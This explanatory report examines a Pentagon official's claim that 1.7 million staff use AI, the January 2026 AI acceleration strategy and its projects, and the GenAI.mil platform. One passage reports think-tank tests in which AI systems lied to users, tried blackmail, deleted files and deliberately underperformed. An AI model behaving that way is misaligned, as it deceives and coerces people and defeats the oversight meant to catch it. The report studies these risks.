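# The Pentagon's Claim That 1.7 Million Staff Use AI

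## What did Emil Michael say, and about whom?

On 26 August 2026, Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), said at a Breitbart News policy event that 1.7 million people in the department were using artificial intelligence. He said the number had previously been "less than 70,000" and put the department's whole workforce at 3.5 million. By his figures, about half of the workforce was using AI.

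Michael was asked about the department's AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Stanley (2026), who runs the department's AI office, told Congress that it was released publicly on 12 January as the AI Acceleration Strategy. The 1.7 million figure is for GenAI.mil, a website that the department opened on 9 December 2025 to give military personnel, civilians and contractors access to commercial generative AI.

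Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a written request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, but it was not yet on GenAI.mil when Michael spoke. The platform had started with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, five days after the Breitbart event. Staff can also use GenAI.mil to build agents, which are AI tools set up to carry out tasks with several steps. Many agents on the platform are custom assistants that staff build without writing code.

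Michael had been giving similar figures for months. In May he told a special operations convention in Tampa, Florida, that the department had about 1.5 million AI users, according to the Department of War's *Senior DoW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026). He repeated that figure in June at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In September the count rose again, to more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) covered a much smaller group of heavy users.

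### The quotation and the paraphrase

In the news report of the August event, the reporter writes in paraphrase that the 1.7 million use AI for "enterprise", "intelligence" and "warfighting". Michael's quoted words cover the number of users, the earlier number and the size of the workforce, but not what the users do with AI.

The three terms are the department's names for its mission areas, and they cover very different kinds of work:

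- **Enterprise** is the business of running a very large organisation: hiring, contracts, budgets, correspondence, reports to Congress. One of Michael's examples in June was an employee who uses AI to write a job description.
- **Intelligence** is the collection and analysis of information about adversaries. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* gives the example of studying foreign military equipment and turning the findings into weapons much faster.
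- **Warfighting** is the planning and conduct of military operations. The software here includes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from sensors to detect objects in real time.

Stanley heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs GenAI.mil and has a separate deputy for each of the three areas. The CDAO's website lists GenAI.mil under enterprise.

Michael often brings up the three areas in the same talk as the number of users, and a listener could easily combine the two, which may explain the paraphrase. In Tampa he gave the 1.5 million figure and then, as a separate point, described the department's use of AI at the enterprise, intelligence and warfighting levels, calling the last the most important. In June he was more specific about who was using GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes him as saying, "Right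 now at this level we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command", which is the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. He said he was talking about "the average employee".

That June remark is a direct quotation and fits the CDAO's own classification of the platform, so it is better evidence of what Michael means by his user count than one paraphrased sentence from August. Some of the 1.7 million surely work in intelligence or in combat units, but Michael does not say in his quoted August remarks that the 1.7 million are spread across all three areas.

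### Michael and his office

Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. His office acts as the department's chief technology officer, a title he also uses himself. He directs the department's research, development and prototyping. According to the Department of War's official biography, *Emil Michael*, the organisations he directly oversees include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and the Missile Defense Agency. He also sets the department's list of critical technology areas, which he has cut to six, including "Applied Artificial Intelligence".

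Michael also oversees the CDAO. Its head answered directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Michael. When Michael gives a number of AI users, he is describing the results of a programme that his subordinates run and by which people will partly judge his tenure. He therefore has good access to the data, but also a reason to present it as favourably as possible.

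He came to the job from the technology business and had worked at the Pentagon before. He earned degrees from Harvard and Stanford Law School, then helped build Tellme Networks. As a White House Fellow, on a one-year government programme for people in early or mid-career, he served as special assistant to the Secretary of Defense and managed projects in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan. He later sat on the Defense Business Board, which advises the department on management. According to Stanford Law School's *Emil Michael, JD '98, Confirmed as Undersecretary of Defense*, he was also chief operating officer of Klout, a social media analytics company.

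Michael's best-known post was as chief business officer of Uber, the ride-hailing company, from 2013 to 2017. According to his official biography, he raised more than $20 billion there and helped create the company's self-driving car unit. In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, he promised to bring in private-sector practices to make the department innovate faster. The Senate confirmed him that May by 54 votes to 43, according to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*, and he took the oath on 20 May, according to Wash100's *Hon. Emil Michael*.

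### One department, two names

Michael's title contains the word "War" because of Executive Order 14347, which President Trump issued in September 2025. The order lets the department call itself the Department of War in communications that no statute governs. The department's legal name is still the Department of Defense, and only Congress can change it.

Officials use both names. On 14 May 2026 Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, addressed a House subcommittee as "the War Department's Chief Technology Officer". Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) listed him in its hearing transcript as Under Secretary of Defense. The department's financial managers kept the legal name in the Department of Defense's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* because a statute requires the report and all the relevant legislation uses "Department of Defense".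 The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, adopted "War" as a secondary title but said this does not affect the office's statutory title or powers (DoW OIG, 2026). Both names, and the abbreviations DoD and DoW, refer to the same organisation and workforce.

### Three million or three and a half?

The share that 1.7 million represents depends on the size of that workforce, and officials do not give one consistent figure for it. In Tampa in May, Michael put the number of users at 1.5 million out of 3 million personnel. At the Hudson Institute in June, he gave the same 1.5 million "out of three-and-a-half million people", which lowered the share from 50% to 43% within weeks. In August he again used the larger workforce figure.

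Other officials have mostly used the smaller figure, about 3 million. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering described GenAI.mil at its launch as a tool for "all 3 million DoW personnel". Stanley wrote in May of extending AI to "over three million users". The press has tended to use the same figure, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is one example.

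The best official count is in the Department of War's *Defense Manpower Profile Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), which the department must by law submit to Congress. It covers four groups: full-time active-duty troops, the National Guard, the federal reserves, and civilians. The Guard and reserves are mostly part-time troops whom the government can call up, and the count includes only the Selected Reserve, the units and individuals with first priority for training and equipment. The civilians are the department's direct employees and some foreign nationals it hires through host governments overseas.

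| Group | Fiscal year 2024, actual | Fiscal year 2026, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty military | 1,280,624 | 1,302,800 |
| National Guard | 428,671 | 431,300 |
| Reserves (Selected Reserve only) | 331,004 | 334,400 |
| Civilians | 830,301 | 802,996 |
| **Total** | **2,870,600** | **2,871,496** |

"Three million" is therefore about 2.87 million rounded up. More recent troop numbers bring the total slightly closer to three million. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* lists 2.12 million active-duty and reserve troops in March 2026, which makes about 2.92 million with the estimated 803,000 civilians. "Over three million" is higher than either total of the official categories.

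Michael's figure of three and a half million is about 630,000 higher than the official total. Growth cannot explain the difference, because that total hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The most likely explanation is that he included contractors, meaning employees of private companies who work for the department under service contracts, often in the same offices as its own staff. The official total excludes them, and the department reports on contracted services in a separate inventory. Contractors can use GenAI.mil, so an official describing everyone with access would have reason to count them. This is an inference, because Michael did not break down the figure in his June remarks.

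The official total also excludes other groups that could account for part of the gap. One is the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of mostly former service members who belong to no unit but whom the government can recall. Another is the staff of what the department calls nonappropriated fund activities, such as shops and recreation centres on bases, whose wages come from those businesses' income rather than from money Congress appropriates.

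Depending on the workforce chosen, the August figure gives these shares:

| Workforce | 1.7 million as a share |
|---|---|
| 3.5 million (Michael, June and August) | 49% |
| 3 million (Michael in May, and most other officials) | 57% |
| 2.87 million (official manpower total) | 59% |

The lowest of these shares may well be the fairest. If the 1.7 million users include contractors, the workforce total must include them too, and dividing by 2.87 million overstates the share. Michael's choice of 3.5 million is more cautious in this respect, and it lowers the share he can claim.

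All of these totals include many people who don't work at desks. More than a quarter of the 2.87 million are in the Guard and reserves, and most of them have civilian jobs and train part-time. The active-duty total for 2026 includes about 148,000 trainees and students, from recruits in basic training to cadets at the service academies. Many others fly aircraft, crew ships or repair vehicles, and may have little need for a chatbot to draft text. If 1.7 million people in this workforce used AI regularly, the adoption rate among those with desk jobs would be higher than the figure of one half suggests.

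## What does the January 2026 AI strategy order?

The strategy that Michael was asked about is a six-page memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January to senior Pentagon leaders, defense agency directors and the commanders of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations (Department of War, 2026). As an internal order, it binds the department's staff but cannot override a statute. Hegseth issued two companion memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

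Hegseth tells the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wants staff to rebuild each process as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing work. He gives no total budget. The money is to come from existing AI programmes, the One Big Beautiful Bill (the 2025 tax and spending law) and a reserve that the department holds back from other budgets.

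### The seven projects

The department is to carry out most of the strategy through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one leader and a sponsoring organisation. Hegseth expects them to produce useful tools and to force the department to sort out the data, computing and rules that its other AI programmes need. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, traced the format to Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to pick out threats in drone video. He told Congress that the department's ordinary procurement programmes suit scale rather than speed, and that before Maven they too often delivered tools that were already obsolete.

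Three of the projects are for warfighting. Swarm Forge is a competition in which military units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. So far the CDAO has used it mainly for drones. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the office asked companies for swarms of at least four aircraft, running software from more than one vendor, that could find and attack targets with little operator intervention. It wanted working packages ready for military units within 90 days. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Ender's Foundry is a simulation project, which Stanley described as a place to develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises.

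The two intelligence projects are less clearly defined. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is the vaguest of the seven. Hegseth wants it to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but does not explain further. Stanley said both projects bring together data that the department keeps apart because different parts of US law govern military operations and intelligence.

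The enterprise group consists of GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. GenAI.mil is to give all three million personnel access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. Enterprise Agents is to produce a playbook for building agents and using them safely in office work. GenAI.mil had already been open for a month when Hegseth issued the memorandum. Michael's 1.7 million figure therefore covers only one of the seven projects and does not show whether the other six are on schedule.

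### Deadlines and waivers

Hegseth set most of his deadlines as a number of days from 9 January. They fall on these dates in 2026:

| Order | Who must carry it out | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least three more AI projects to follow the first seven | Each military department, combatant command and defense agency | 8 February |
| Hand the CDAO an up-to-date catalogue of data | Military departments and other components | 8 February |
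| Appoint an AI Integration Lead | Each service chief and combatant commander | 8 February |
| Submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff | Each component | 10 March |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | CDAO | 9 April |
| Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 8 July |
| Hold first demonstrations by the intended users | The seven projects | 9 July |

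Other orders have no end date. The projects must show their progress to the deputy secretary and Michael every month. The CDAO must arrange with suppliers for new models to reach staff within 30 days of their public release, and the department must treat meeting that deadline as a primary criterion when it buys models.

Hegseth authorized the CDAO to order the release of any of the department's data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose. An office that refuses has seven days to justify its refusal to Michael, who must resolve the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary.

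Michael also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The power is broad because many of the rules that delay software are the department's own. One is the authorisation to operate, the security approval a program needs before it can run on a government network. Hegseth's list of likely barriers also includes testing and certification, so the board can waive both paperwork and checks on whether a system works. He tells officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war".

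The contract language on lawful use reflects Hegseth's demand for models without supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. That demand led to the department's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The objectivity benchmarks are meant to exclude models with what he calls ideological "tuning".

### Usage as a basis for funding

Hegseth also orders the CDAO to measure AI "usage and mission impact". Decisions about future funding and which tools to retire "will principally be made on the basis of these metrics". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed.

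The department has a history of buying obsolete tools, so it makes sense for it to keep the products its staff use and drop the rest, as a software company does. But unlike a company's customers, the department's staff were told what to use. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes Hegseth's message to the workforce when GenAI.mil opened: "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it". Staff may have logged in because they were told to just as easily as because they found it useful.

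Usage is also much easier to measure than impact. A website can count its visitors automatically, but measuring impact requires knowing how long a task took before, how long it takes now, and whether the result is as good. Hegseth defined neither metric, and the department has mostly published usage figures. For GenAI.mil's first six months, the CDAO reported more than 1.6 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. On impact, it said that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days", without naming the tasks or saying how many there were. When the Department of War added Grok in August, it again cited 1.7 million users, in the same paragraph that called the launch a milestone for the strategy.

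The CDAO designs the metrics and reports the results for a platform it runs, and the platform's future funding depends largely on those results. This arrangement can raise the published number without anyone falsifying anything, because an official who can choose what to count has a financial reason to count everyone who has ever logged in rather than everyone who logged in last week.

Even the count of agents is imprecise. The CDAO's figure of "hundreds of thousands" covers a period that ended in early June, but at the end of that month Stanley put the number at more than 100,000, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The CDAO and Stanley may have been counting different things, such as all agents ever deployed and those still available.

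At least one other federal agency has moved away from usage counts. In *CMS CIO Patrick Newbold Discusses AI Adoption Outcome Metric*, Bennet (2026) reported in September that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs large public health insurance programmes, was shifting its focus from how much its staff used AI to outcomes.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In the memorandum, Hegseth puts the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. In AI research, the word means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. In management, it can mean agreement between offices, and Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" in that everyday sense elsewhere. On either reading, he is accepting less checking in return for speed.

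If he did mean the behaviour of AI systems, the risk is real. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, described tests in which AI systems lied to users, tried to blackmail them, deleted files and deliberately underperformed. It called such scheming a new kind of insider threat for armed forces and said it requires new methods of evaluation and monitoring.

The best argument for speed is that the department takes so long to approve software. Stanley said in June that an authorisation to operate can take up to two years, Edwards reported. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model that takes that long to approve is several versions old before staff can use it. Waiting may not be safer either, since older models tend to make more mistakes. Hegseth comes close to this point when he writes that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day".

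Supporters also cite competition with China. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Michael said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the military's AI programme, quotes a similar warning from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who blames regulation and bureaucracy for what he sees as the West's loss of deterrence against China. Palantir sells the department the software behind Maven, so he has an obvious interest. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and now an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Washington Examiner that the department's access to these systems was "long overdue".

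The most detailed criticism comes from Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Jordan Kane is a former adviser at the government's watchdog for Afghanistan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but they object that waiving the requirement to test a model doesn't supply the people, computers and data needed to find out whether the model works.

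They say the department is short of all of these. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the CDAO's own Responsible AI unit has lost people to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. The department therefore relies on benchmark results from the companies that sell the models. The Brennan Center also complains that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons and its work on the risk of civilian harm while speeding up AI adoption.

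Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste defeats its own purpose. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will find ways around it. Operators can also trust a system too much, even one with decades of testing and a single job, like the Patriot air defence system. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew, after operators had learned to trust the largely automatic system without question.

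The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Stanley's two years are for security approval, which checks whether a program endangers the network it runs on. Kane and Chaudhry are mainly worried about whether the model does what its supplier claims. They would speed up the first check by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously, but keep the second as an independent test that nobody can waive. This seems right, because it would give Hegseth much of the speed he wants, and the case for speed offers little reason to skip the second test.

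The balance of risk must also differ between projects, although Hegseth applies one sentence to all seven. An employee can correct a bad job description from GenAI.mil, but a mistake by a targeting agent could kill the wrong people. For Agent Network, the department has promised more caution than the memorandum calls for. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* said that the system would not select or strike targets by itself and would undergo "rigorous testing". Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department has enough testers to keep such a promise.

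### Did the projects meet the July deadline?

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status. They do not say which of the seven projects had failed to hold one. The public record is more mixed than their account suggests, though there is little information on most of the projects.

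GenAI.mil had met any reasonable version of the test before Hegseth set it, since its intended users were already using it.

Swarm Forge has the next best claim to have met the deadline. At Camp Blanding, Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering called this an early preview of the project. DefenseScoop dates a swarm demonstration at the same base to 8 January, the day before the memorandum. The CDAO then planned a larger event, Crucible 2, for 22 to 26 June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), written three weeks before the planned dates, reports that the CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions. If the event went ahead on those dates, Swarm Forge beat the deadline by about two weeks. The CDAO's own *Organization* page has since credited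 the project with taking new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, but it does not name the drones or the units.

Agent Network looks late. According to MeriTalk, the department announced its launch on 25 June, two weeks before the 9 July deadline. The suppliers are Palantir and a smaller company called Lumbra, and three combatant commands are partners. The CDAO plans to build a framework first and deploy the first targeting agents "within the first year". The department did not announce a prototype demonstration in June, though one could still have happened by the deadline.

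Less information is available on the remaining four. The CDAO supported a Navy hackathon in San Diego from 16 to 19 June, where military staff and technology companies were to build working software for Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents, among others. Stanley said in May that the Indo-Pacific Command was a co-lead of Project Grant. He described only the aims of Ender's Foundry. None of this is a demonstration of the tools by the people who will use them.

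Stanley told Congress in the same testimony that the CDAO had launched all seven projects. Six weeks later, the department announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network. Officials evidently use "launched" loosely, and a project they describe that way may have produced little.

So Kane and Chaudhry go too far when they write that the department had made no statements about the projects. They may well be right that most of the seven projects missed the deadline. But Hegseth asked for progress reports to the deputy secretary and Michael, and did not require the department to publish anything. Some demonstrations may have taken place in private, particularly in the intelligence projects.

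There is even less evidence on whether the department met the contract and benchmark deadlines. It was demanding lawful-use terms from Anthropic by about the end of February, well before the 8 July deadline, but that doesn't show that it put standard language into every AI contract. When it announced Grok in August, the department gave the model's security grade but mentioned no objectivity benchmark, although Hegseth had made such benchmarks a primary criterion for buying models.

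A shortage of money may have slowed some of the work. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) points out that commands mostly buy AI software from their operations and maintenance budgets, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran has drained those budgets. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but the request had no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells military planning software, and he acknowledges that it would gain from such a line.

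The CDAO itself now has a new name. Newsroom America reported on 13 November that the department had redesignated it the Super Intelligence Office.

### The 30-day rule on GenAI.mil

The rule on new models is easier to check, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model and when the department offers it to staff.

The department announced on 22 December 2025 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, with the first deployment planned for early 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI’s Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*. When the department announced ChatGPT in February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described it as joining Grok and Gemini, as though Grok were already available. In June, OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT on the platform in July. Staff got both chatbots on 31 August, more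 than eight months after the Grok announcement and more than six months after the ChatGPT announcement. Until then, they had used the platform for almost nine months with only Gemini. Claude was never added because of the contract dispute.

ChatGPT also ran an older model when it opened to staff. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use GPT-5.4 Terra, and that GPT-5.6 Terra, which the source called the company's latest frontier model, would follow "soon". Whether this broke the rule depends on how long version 5.6 had been public by then. Grok is harder to judge because the department's announcement did not give its version number.

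Hegseth told the CDAO to establish arrangements with suppliers that would allow deployment within 30 days, which does not guarantee that every model will arrive on time. Adding a new supplier also takes more work than updating an existing one. These are fair points in the CDAO's defense, but Hegseth's stated purpose was for personnel to have "the latest and greatest AI models", and for most of 2026 they had models from only one company.

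Security approval is the most likely cause of the delay, except in Claude's case. Contracting had already become faster. Stanley said the CDAO had cut the time needed for one flexible type of award from years to as little as 45 days. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers in which none reported a security approval in under six months, even though the Barrier Removal Board could waive the department's own rules. Stanley was testing AI agents to write some of the compliance documents.

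The department had also not finished carrying out the order to offer GenAI.mil at every level of classification. Stanley said at the end of June that it was still "looking at" higher levels, and MeriTalk reported that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that arrived in August are for unclassified work. President Trump had repeated the one-month target for new models in a national security memorandum of 5 June. According to Kane and Chaudhry, he did not say which office would make sure the models were reliable or direct any money to that work.

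## What is GenAI.mil, and how does it work?

GenAI.mil is a portal to private companies' AI models. Users log in and choose the department's version of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok, each with its own features. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's office, built the site, according to the CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

### Who can log in

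GenAI.mil users need a Common Access Card, the department's smart identity card, and a connection to its unclassified network. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026) lists both requirements. It is a guide for technical staff by a programme manager at the office that oversees the department's technical standards. Marines may log in only on government equipment, according to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a reference page for Marines.

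Coast Guard commanders announced in December 2025 that their personnel can log in too (U.S. Coast Guard, *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The Coast Guard is a military service but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the Pentagon leaves it out of its workforce totals. If the CDAO counts Coast Guard users, some of the 1.7 million work for another department.

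### What Impact Level 5 allows

The department gives each cloud service an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data it may hold is. All three products on GenAI.mil have cleared Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for sensitive data that is not classified. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which staff may not freely release. Examples include a company's confidential bid and technical drawings of equipment. A contracting officer can therefore upload a bid to GenAI.mil, although department policy forbids her to paste it into the public ChatGPT.

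Secret data requires Level 6, a grade that applies to the whole environment around a model, including the servers, the network and the access controls. GenAI.mil runs on the unclassified network, so it cannot lawfully hold secret data, however secure the model is. A Marine who pastes in a secret document commits a security violation and can face disciplinary action, according to Semper Admin Portal.

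Getting a model to Level 5 takes months, and for ChatGPT it took from February to August 2026. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the department's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways that an attacker could get into it, or that the model could get out.

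The rules on personal data have loosened. In January, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) barred Marines from entering any personally identifiable information. Olness stated the same rule for the whole platform in August, and Military Times reported it as Navy policy when ChatGPT arrived. By 29 November, a newer authorisation had replaced the Marine Corps rule. It permits 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, passport details, biometrics and religious preference.

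Health records are still off limits, but the boundary is confusing because "medical information" is one of the 36 permitted categories while "protected health information" is forbidden. Semper Admin Portal advises Marines to keep all medical records and healthcare data out of GenAI.mil.

The new rule makes the platform far more useful for personnel work, because nearly every personnel document contains a name. Read strictly, the January rule barred Marines from drafting an award citation without first removing the recipient's name and rank. But a breach of the platform, or a careless user, could now expose much more personal information.

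Checking each document's markings does not remove every risk. Olness warns of "classification by aggregation", in which several unclassified facts reveal something secret when combined. A list of parts, a delivery schedule and unit locations might each be harmless, but together they could show where a force is preparing to operate. People have always been able to make this mistake by hand, but an AI tool that combines large sets of data in seconds makes it easier, and the user may not notice.

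### Where a prompt goes

The user's text goes to a copy of the model that the supplier keeps separate from its public service. Google runs Gemini in its commercial cloud and uses software, rather than physically separate data centres, to isolate the government's share. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public sector business, said this lets the company get new software accredited faster than its competitors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

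Her own example was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached GenAI.mil in April, eight weeks after Google's commercial customers got it. That is nearly twice the 30-day target Hegseth set in January. But staff had already been using a preview version for several weeks, so the preview may have come close to meeting the target.

OpenAI runs its version in what it calls "authorized government cloud infrastructure". In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep data from the platform in the government environment and not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Google Cloud (2025) made a similar promise about its "public models".

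These promises address the main worry, that sensitive text could resurface in an answer to a member of the public. Read literally, they would still allow a supplier to use the data to improve a government-only model. Olness also tells users that their queries do not train public commercial models. He is referring to the whole platform, but he wrote almost four weeks before Grok was added.

After a user logs out, the platform keeps their conversations, including anything they uploaded, so that they can return to them later.

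### What each product does

| Product | Supplier | Opened to staff | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google | 9 December 2025 | Chat, uploaded files, web search, longer research tasks; agent building from 10 March 2026; policy search from 26 June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | 31 August 2026 | Chat, files, projects, custom GPTs |
| Grok for Government | Starshield AI | 31 August 2026 | Choice of reasoning modes, workspaces, projects, playbooks |

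Chat works much as it does on the public versions. Users type a request, read the answer and ask for changes. They can also upload PDF, Word and plain text files and ask for a summary, a comparison or a rewrite. They can keep the conversations and files for one piece of work together in a project, so they don't have to supply the background each time.

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a recurring task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. Grok's playbooks seem to serve a similar purpose. The department's announcement, which Lopez quotes, describes them as reusable and as a way to "capture and scale institutional knowledge". Grok also lets users choose between a fast mode and an expert mode, or let the software choose. The Department of War says OpenAI plans to add more features to ChatGPT Mil over time.

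A user could do most office tasks with any of the three products. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. An OpenAI official suggested that logistics staff could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the department proposed Grok for market research and supply-chain management. None of these preferences or suggestions is based on a published comparison of the models doing military work.

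### How a model answers from documents

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That training didn't include a contract drafted yesterday, and it may not have included the department's internal rules. GenAI.mil addresses this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant text and then gives it to the model along with the question.

Suppose that an employee asks who must approve a contract for temporary staff. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

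1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. It converts the employee's question in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
3. It places those passages in the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
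4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

Each step can go wrong. When the software splits a document, a rule may end up in one passage and its exception in the next, and the search may find only the rule. The search also measures how similar two texts are, not whether a text is still in force, so a cancelled policy on temporary staff may match the question as well as the policy that replaced it. Even when the search finds the right passages, the model can misread them or fill a gap with something it learned in training.

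Olness writes that retrieval restricts the AI to answering "exclusively" from the user's documents. This is too strong, because telling the AI to rely on certain passages makes it less likely to invent answers but cannot prevent it from doing so. At the launch, the CDAO claimed only that retrieval and Google Search together "dramatically" reduce the risk of invented answers. Olness more usefully advises readers to check the cited source and search the original document by hand in case the AI left out important context, which would be largely unnecessary if the restriction were complete.

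Since June, staff have been able to use this method on the department's own policies. GAMECHANGER was a separate search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. The CDAO closed it on 26 June and moved its contents to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Stanley said the move would simplify access by putting the search in a place open to every employee. But when the old application closed, users got only a beta, or trial, version of the new one, with the full version due later in the summer. Out-of-date documents are also a bigger danger in a collection of this size than in a handful of files that the user chose.

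Olness describes a further step in which GenAI.mil draws on the War Data Platform, the department's central store of data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. An engineer could ask which materials a military standard requires and, in the same request, what the department has paid for them. The AI would have the same permissions as the engineer, so it could not fetch data the engineer isn't allowed to see. Combining documents with data also creates a new kind of error. In Olness's example, an AI blames a part's failures on a technical standard when the cause was a problem with the supplier.

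It is hard to tell how much of this already works. Olness writes that the combination "is happening now", but he calls his most impressive examples "visionary". One of his backup slides shows the prompt he gave an AI tool to start writing the guide. His account of the basic functions agrees with the Marine Corps order, but what he says about the data connection needs better support.

### Agents

Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government* that Google had added a tool called Agent Designer to Gemini on 10 March. It came with eight ready-made agents, according to 9to5Google. Users build new ones by describing the job in plain English, either by answering the tool's questions or by filling in the settings directly. An agent can work with different sources of data, and its builder can share it with colleagues. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested agents that write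 reports after an operation, turn images into memos or analyse financial data.

A Pentagon official told a conference that users had built more than 100,000 agents by late April, Nextgov/FCW reported. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, said the software was changing from a chat window into "an actual platform where it can run tasks on its own".

At least one user disagrees. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil who said in September, "I can't build agents." The official also complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and had no API, which would let other programs use it directly. The official pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes with it could replace four hours on government systems.

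Agent Designer had been available for six months by then, so the official probably meant agents that act in other programs, such as by sorting and answering email. Kliger and the official can both be right. An employee can build an assistant that turns rough notes into a report in the correct format, but must still copy the notes in and the report out. If most agents on GenAI.mil are like this, they are closer to saved instructions than to software that works unsupervised.

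### Secret and top-secret networks

The department has planned classified versions of GenAI.mil since at least January, when the Marine Corps listed them among future features but gave no date. In March, Michael said, "We're starting with unclassified because that's where most of the users are". He said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that classified and top secret would follow, and the department was already talking to Google about classified use of its agents.

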